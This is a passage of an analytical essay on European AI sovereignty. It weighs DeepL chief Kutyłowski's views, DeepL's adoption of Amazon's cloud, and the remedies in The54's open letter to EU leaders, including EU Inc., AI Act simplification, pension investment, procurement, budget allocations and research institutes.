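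But specialised models offer less protection against the danger that worries Mensch. A translation model would not help a bank whose programmers have lost access to their coding assistant. The market for a specialised model can also shrink, as DeepL's did once general-purpose chatbots could translate well enough for many users.

DeepL would benefit if governments and companies came to prefer European models of any kind, so Kutyłowski has a commercial interest in the vaguer phrase. Mensch's interest is even plainer, since he heads the laboratory that would receive much of the money. Junestrand has the opposite interest. Each is arguing for what his own company sells, so their motives give little reason to favor one of them over the others. It makes more sense to compare which dependence each is willing to accept.

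### Ownership, or control and choice

Junestrand accepts dependence on American models, but he told the Turin audience that sovereignty matters in energy, defence and infrastructure. Puel (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, likewise looks for a middle course between the illusion of total sovereignty and resignation to being a vassal. Being selective is sensible, but it leaves open what Europe should control itself.

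Cornelißen proposes judging a company's independence by what it would take to stop using a model, rather than by who owns the model. He argues that for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is as much somebody else's as one from San Francisco, though under a different legal framework. A company gains more independence by writing its software so that it can swap models, and by choosing in advance a replacement it could run itself if necessary. Any company can start on this now without waiting for a European frontier laboratory.

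The test works best for a single company. If every European company prepares to switch, but only between American suppliers, Europe as a whole still has no alternative to them. For the choice to mean much in a political crisis, somebody has to own an acceptable alternative. Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* makes a cultural argument for ownership, which is that American models increasingly carry a US-centred view of the world. Switching suppliers does little about that if they all share that view.

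### DeepL on Amazon's cloud

DeepL's own sovereignty came into question in 2026, when it announced that it would start using Amazon Web Services, an American cloud provider. Sifted's *Europe is a digital colony* (2026) reported that Amazon would provide infrastructure for some of DeepL's services and act as a subprocessor, the EU data protection term for a company that handles personal data on behalf of another company's processor. Critics complained on Reddit and LinkedIn. One of them, apparently a customer, wrote that they had chosen DeepL over its American rivals because "they were a German company, on German infrastructure, under German law", and that this reason no longer existed.

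The complaint was imprecise, because DeepL was still a German company and already did some of its computing in Sweden. But the critic's legal concern was real, since American authorities can in some circumstances order an American cloud provider to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. A law firm translating a confidential contract may care more about this than about who trained the model.

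DeepL still owns its models, which is what Kutyłowski asks of Europe, though it has moved further away from "the whole value chain". It also has more control than Legora over the models it uses. Anthropic or OpenAI could withdraw a model that Legora uses, while DeepL could move its models to another cloud or back to its own machines, though that would take money and time.

DeepL's customers may see this differently. Those who can keep all their texts on DeepL's own servers have lost nothing and may have gained an option, but the rest must accept Amazon or find another translator, and DeepL's ownership of the model doesn't help them. Kutyłowski counts DeepL's European identity among its advantages, but the more the company relies on American infrastructure, the less that identity will appeal to the buyers who care about it most.

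## The remedies he backs and the industry groups behind them

The longest list of remedies Kutyłowski has signed is an open letter with 58 other signatories, "An Urgent Call: Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution". They addressed it to the EU's 27 heads of state and government and to the presidents of the European Council and the Commission. *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists DeepL's chief executive among the signatories. Kostanic and Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026) both give his name.

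The group calls itself The54, for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, though Kostanic counts 30 entrepreneurs and 29 scientists. Piotr Sankowski, the Polish computer scientist who criticises Europe's national silos, helped start it. Other signatories include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the economist Philippe Aghion, Octave Klaba of the French cloud company OVHcloud and Anton Osika of Lovable. Lovable builds on other companies' models while DeepL trains its own, so people on either side of the dispute over frontier models could sign.

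The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) gives its publication date as 15 October, the day EU leaders adopted conclusions on competitiveness and the next long-term budget (European Council, 2026). The press reported the letter's release only on 18 November, eight days before a special summit on that budget.

Kutyłowski's signature is weaker evidence of his views than an interview, because it shows that he accepts the letter as a whole but not that he would have chosen these demands himself. At re:publica in May 2025 he mainly asked politicians for prestige, whereas the signatories want new laws, public money and government orders. Either his view has changed or he was willing to endorse more than he would ask for on his own.

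### One set of company rules

The first priority is simpler regulation, including a 28th regime. This would be a set of EU-wide company rules that a firm could choose instead of national ones. A German start-up that expands to France today usually sets up a second company under French law, with its own paperwork and accounts. Under a 28th regime, it would incorporate once and follow the same rules in every member state. Investors would benefit too, because their lawyers would have only one type of company to learn.

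The EU has tried something like this before. Since 2004, companies have been able to choose a European legal form, the *Societas Europaea* (SE), as DeepL did, whose legal name is DeepL SE. But the SE leaves many questions to the law of the country where the company is registered, so a German SE and a Polish one follow partly different rules. This is presumably why the signatories ask for a "true" 28th regime.

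The new version is called EU Inc. National governments settled their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Council adopts position on a new EU corporate law for innovative companies* (2026). They have to agree on a text with the European Parliament before EU Inc. becomes law.

One objection is that a new European company form could give firms another way to avoid German rules on employee representation. German companies have to give employees seats on the supervisory board once they reach a certain size, and critics complain that some became SEs while they were still small and so avoided the stricter rules as they grew. The new form may also achieve too little, because a firm with one registration would still face 27 sets of tax and employment rules.

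The signatories want all member states to treat stock options alike. An option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, and start-ups use options to attract people whose salaries they cannot match. Some countries tax the gain before the employee can sell the shares, which is a serious problem at a private company like DeepL, whose shares are not traded on a stock market. Tax decisions at EU level normally need unanimous agreement, so a single government could block the change.

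### The AI Act

The signatories also want the EU to turn its review of digital laws into "binding simplification". They call the first Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to those laws, a welcome start. The package postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

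In November 2025, about two weeks before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Kutyłowski had gone further, telling Table.Media that "the easiest way would be not to have an AI Act." The letter's signatories demand simplification but do not ask for the act to be scrapped. They write that Europe must always protect human safety and fundamental rights, and that it can do so without burying innovators in bureaucracy.

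The two positions are compatible, since someone who would prefer to have no Act can still support a lighter one. He also said "easiest", which does not quite mean "best". But the remark is more radical than both the letter and his comments on regulation at re:publica six months earlier. His signature on the letter is no reason to read the remark as milder than it was, and the other 58 signatories may not share the view he expressed in it.

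The postponement probably helps DeepL's customers more than DeepL itself. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It is unlikely to include an ordinary business translation tool, but a bank or an employer may well have high-risk systems of its own. If the Act made DeepL's customers hesitate, as Kutyłowski told Atomico, a later deadline might help the company's sales a little. It could also prolong the hesitation, because customers have longer to wonder whether the rules will change again.

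The stronger objection is that delaying the Act's safeguards harms the people they are meant to protect, such as someone whom an automated system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan. Simplification that removes duplicate reporting does not harm these people.

### Pension savings and government orders

The second priority is to keep companies in Europe as they grow. The54 argues that too many Europeans start companies in the United States or move there in later funding rounds. The signatories want founders to have better access to computing power and more flexible licences for intellectual property. They also want European pension funds and insurers to put some of their customers' savings into funds that finance scale-ups.

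Ontario teachers' pension savings have already helped finance DeepL in this way. The signatories want European pension funds to do the same for European companies.

If a pension fund with €10 billion moved 1% of it into growth funds, it would supply €100 million. If those growth funds lost half their value, the pension fund's members would lose 0.5% of their savings, which seems tolerable. Closing the annual gap of €80 billion that the EIB Group describes would be harder, because pension funds and insurers would have to invest 1% of €8 trillion every year, at least until the first investments paid off.

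The main objection is that savers would bear the risk of an industrial policy. A pension fund that avoids European growth funds may have judged that their returns are too low for the risk. Removing rules that prevent a fund from investing is easier to defend than pressing it to invest. Pension savings are also spread unevenly across countries. Germany's state pension pays retirees mostly out of current workers' contributions and has little to invest, while the Netherlands has very large pension funds. Dutch savers might reasonably ask why they should finance German companies.

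The Commission has so far concentrated on removing obstacles to investment. In November 2025 it proposed making it easier for workplace pension funds to invest in unlisted companies. A year later, according to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), the European Parliament voted on investor protection rules for households that invest their own money. Neither step requires anyone to invest in a European scale-up.

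The signatories also want governments to act as anchor customers, large early buyers whose orders help a supplier grow. A ministry that signs a three-year contract gives a young company predictable income and a reference to show other customers, which make it easier to raise growth capital. Unlike a grant, an order also tests whether the product is good.

Under their third priority, they add a more immediate request for the EU to direct its current IT budgets towards European AI providers. DeepL could benefit from this more than most of the companies whose founders signed, because EU institutions work in 24 official languages and spend heavily on translation. DeepL could supplement or replace the Commission's own machine translation service, eTranslation. Klaba's OVHcloud, which sells cloud services, could gain too. The signatories are therefore partly asking the EU to buy from their own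 companies, though that doesn't make the request wrong.

A World Trade Organization agreement limits how far the EU can go, because it opens much of the EU's and the United States' public purchasing to each other's companies. The Commission has planned since early 2025 to introduce a European preference for strategic technologies, but it would have to use the agreement's exceptions or risk a dispute with Washington. A preference might also leave public offices paying more for a worse product, and a supplier with a guaranteed customer has less reason to improve.

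Somebody would also have to define a European provider. DeepL would be a hard case because it has foreign investors and uses Amazon's cloud. A definition based on the head office would include it, while one based on who can access the data might exclude part of what it sells. Open-source supporters would set a different condition. More than 40 organisations signed a letter, coordinated by Mozilla, asking Europe to build its sovereignty on AI that anyone can inspect and reuse, according to Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI*. DeepL would have trouble meeting that condition because it keeps its models closed.

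The signatories' request for open data raises a similar conflict. They want investment in open datasets and legal certainty about reusing publicly available data. DeepL would gain from both because it trains its models on translated text. But many authors and translators think a company should ask or pay before it trains a model on their work, and a law that settled the question could give them a clear right to refuse.

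### A dedicated share of the EU budget

The third priority is money for AI in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. The signatories want a dedicated allocation in both the planned European Competitiveness Fund and the next research programme, which would prevent officials from spending the money on something else when priorities change. They do not name a sum, but ask for an amount "visible from Washington and Beijing" that would bring in several times as much private investment.

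Kostanic cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the EU had roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, against about 72% for the United States. The EU's main answer is to build AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for developing and running AI. Von der Leyen said in Dublin on 13 November that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, November 2026). The signatories point out that American companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure this year alone.

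Public money can't close a gap of that size. European Council President António Costa has proposed a budget of about €1.78 trillion for the seven years, or roughly €254 billion a year for everything the EU does, including farm subsidies and aid to poorer regions. A tenth of that for AI, which no government has suggested, would be about €25 billion a year. The argument therefore depends on how much private investment the public money attracts.

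Governments often exaggerate this effect. If, for example, the EU puts in €10 billion and private investors add €30 billion, each public euro appears to have produced four euros of investment. But if private investors would have spent €20 billion anyway, the programme has added only €20 billion in total, or two euros for each public one. An allocation for AI could still be worthwhile at that rate, but it would have to be much larger to have the effect its supporters expect.

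The immediate problem is that there is no budget yet. The Commission proposed nearly €2 trillion in July 2025, and Costa's version of 21 November was about 10% smaller. He would cut the heading for competitiveness, prosperity and security by about 16% (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*, 2026). The summit ended early on 27 November without a deal, and leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*, 2026).

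The two politicians most closely linked to Kutyłowski's efforts have mixed interests in the EU budget. Chancellor Merz, whom he advises through the strategy group, urged the EU to give priority to competitiveness and defence but said that even Costa's reduced budget was too large. With a smaller total, funding AI would require deeper cuts elsewhere. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, called on other European leaders to join The54's initiative. But Poland belongs to the Friends of Cohesion, a group of 17 countries that wants to protect farm subsidies and regional funds, which compete with AI for the same money.

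The signatories overstate the risk when they warn that what this budget does not secure "will not exist before 2035". The EU revised its current long-term budget partway through, in 2024, and national governments can finance AI themselves at any time. Delay is a more realistic danger. Zhu and colleagues report analysts' warnings that missing the year-end target could push the talks into the second half of 2027, because France elects a president that spring. That would hurt a new fund more than existing programmes, which can usually continue for a while on their current terms.

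### Institutes for AI researchers

The signatories' fourth priority is "flagship" research institutions that work only on AI. The EU and its member states would fund them jointly for the long term, guarantee them computing power and let them govern themselves by scientific merit. The institutions would work closely with European companies. They would be modelled on the ELLIS Institutes, which belong to a European network of machine learning researchers.

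The signatories are gloomier about talent than Kutyłowski usually sounds in interviews. They agree with him that Europe educates many of the best people, but add that "too often they do their best work for foreign companies". LeCun, for example, was born and educated in France but spent years leading AI research at Meta, the American owner of Facebook.

Researchers have long argued over whether the EU should have one institute or several. About five years after the EU's first AI strategy of 2018, *AI made in Europe*, from the European network of AI laboratories CLAIRE, argued that investment had mostly failed because the EU spread modest sums widely and hoped coordination would produce large effects. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* promotes a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva where many countries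 share one very expensive set of machines.

CLAIRE's criticism also applies partly to The54. A few well-funded institutes would be better than dozens of small projects, but every government will want one, and 27 flagships would also spread the money thinly. The Commission has so far chosen something looser than either. In autumn 2025 it started a pilot called RAISE, a virtual institute meant to pool computing power, data and researchers for AI in science.

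The usual objection to flagship institutes is that they may train people for American employers. An institute can offer freedom and computing power, but it probably cannot match the pay at the richest laboratories, and many of its graduates will want to build products. Close ties to companies would help only if Europe had enough companies to employ the graduates, which depends on growth capital. The scientists who signed also stand to benefit, since Sankowski and others like him run the kind of institute that would receive the money.

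### Yearly targets

The last priority is a strategy with measurable targets for investment, computing power, talent and the use of AI. According to Rzeczpospolita, the signatories want the Commission and EU leaders to adopt these targets and heads of government to review progress every year. Kostanic reports that the group also plans its own AI index. The index could matter more than the official review, because governments seldom want to publicise targets they have missed.

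EU leaders have set ambitious economic targets before. In 2000 they promised to make Europe the world's most competitive knowledge economy by 2010. In 2002 they added a target of spending 3% of economic output on research and development, and the EU is still well short of it. Heads of government reviewed progress regularly in those years too, but they could not compel each other to spend more.

The choice of target would also settle whether Europe needs its own models, a question the signatories can otherwise leave open. Europe could meet a target for the use of AI entirely with American models. That would suit von der Leyen's plan to put AI into hospitals and factories, but it would do nothing for Kutyłowski's aim of keeping the value of the models in Europe. A target for computing power would do little more for that aim, because an American company can own a data centre in Europe.

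The letter's first result so far is another summit. Tusk plans to hold it in Warsaw in early 2027, according to Interia Biznes' *Donald Tusk zapowiada szczyt w Warszawie. "Rewolucja AI nie będzie czekać"* (2026). He said the aim was to coordinate joint action, not to adopt another set of declarations.

### The EU AI Champions Initiative

A larger business group, the EU AI Champions Initiative, has campaigned for some of the same changes. It began in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris with more than 60 European companies, from start-ups to industrial groups. General Catalyst, an American investment firm that also backs Legora, leads it. The European Tech Champions Initiative, which has supported DeepL, is a separate public scheme.

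Investors connected with the launch earmarked €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years, or €30 billion a year, which is large compared with the EIB Group's €80 billion gap. But the earmark is conditional, so it is a statement of intent, and some of the money would probably have gone to European companies anyway.

In mid-2025 the group published a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The delay would have covered the duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and those for high-risk systems, due a year later. In the *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), companies and associations had already asked for a revision of the draft law. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but the Omnibus gave high-risk systems due to comply in August 2026 another 16 months.

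DeepL is not on the published list of the initiative's founding partners, but the initiative has grown to more than 110 organisations and DeepL may have joined since. Neither DeepL nor Kutyłowski appears among the signatories of the pause letter. Mensch signed it for Mistral, Mati Staniszewski for ElevenLabs and Grazia Vittadini for Lufthansa, another company with a seat in the Chancellor's strategy group. Staniszewski later also signed The54's letter, so the two campaigns overlap.

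There is little reason to attribute the initiative's programme to Kutyłowski. Its founders want Europe to lead in applied AI and accept that it "cannot compete in every domain", while he wants Europe to have the whole value chain.
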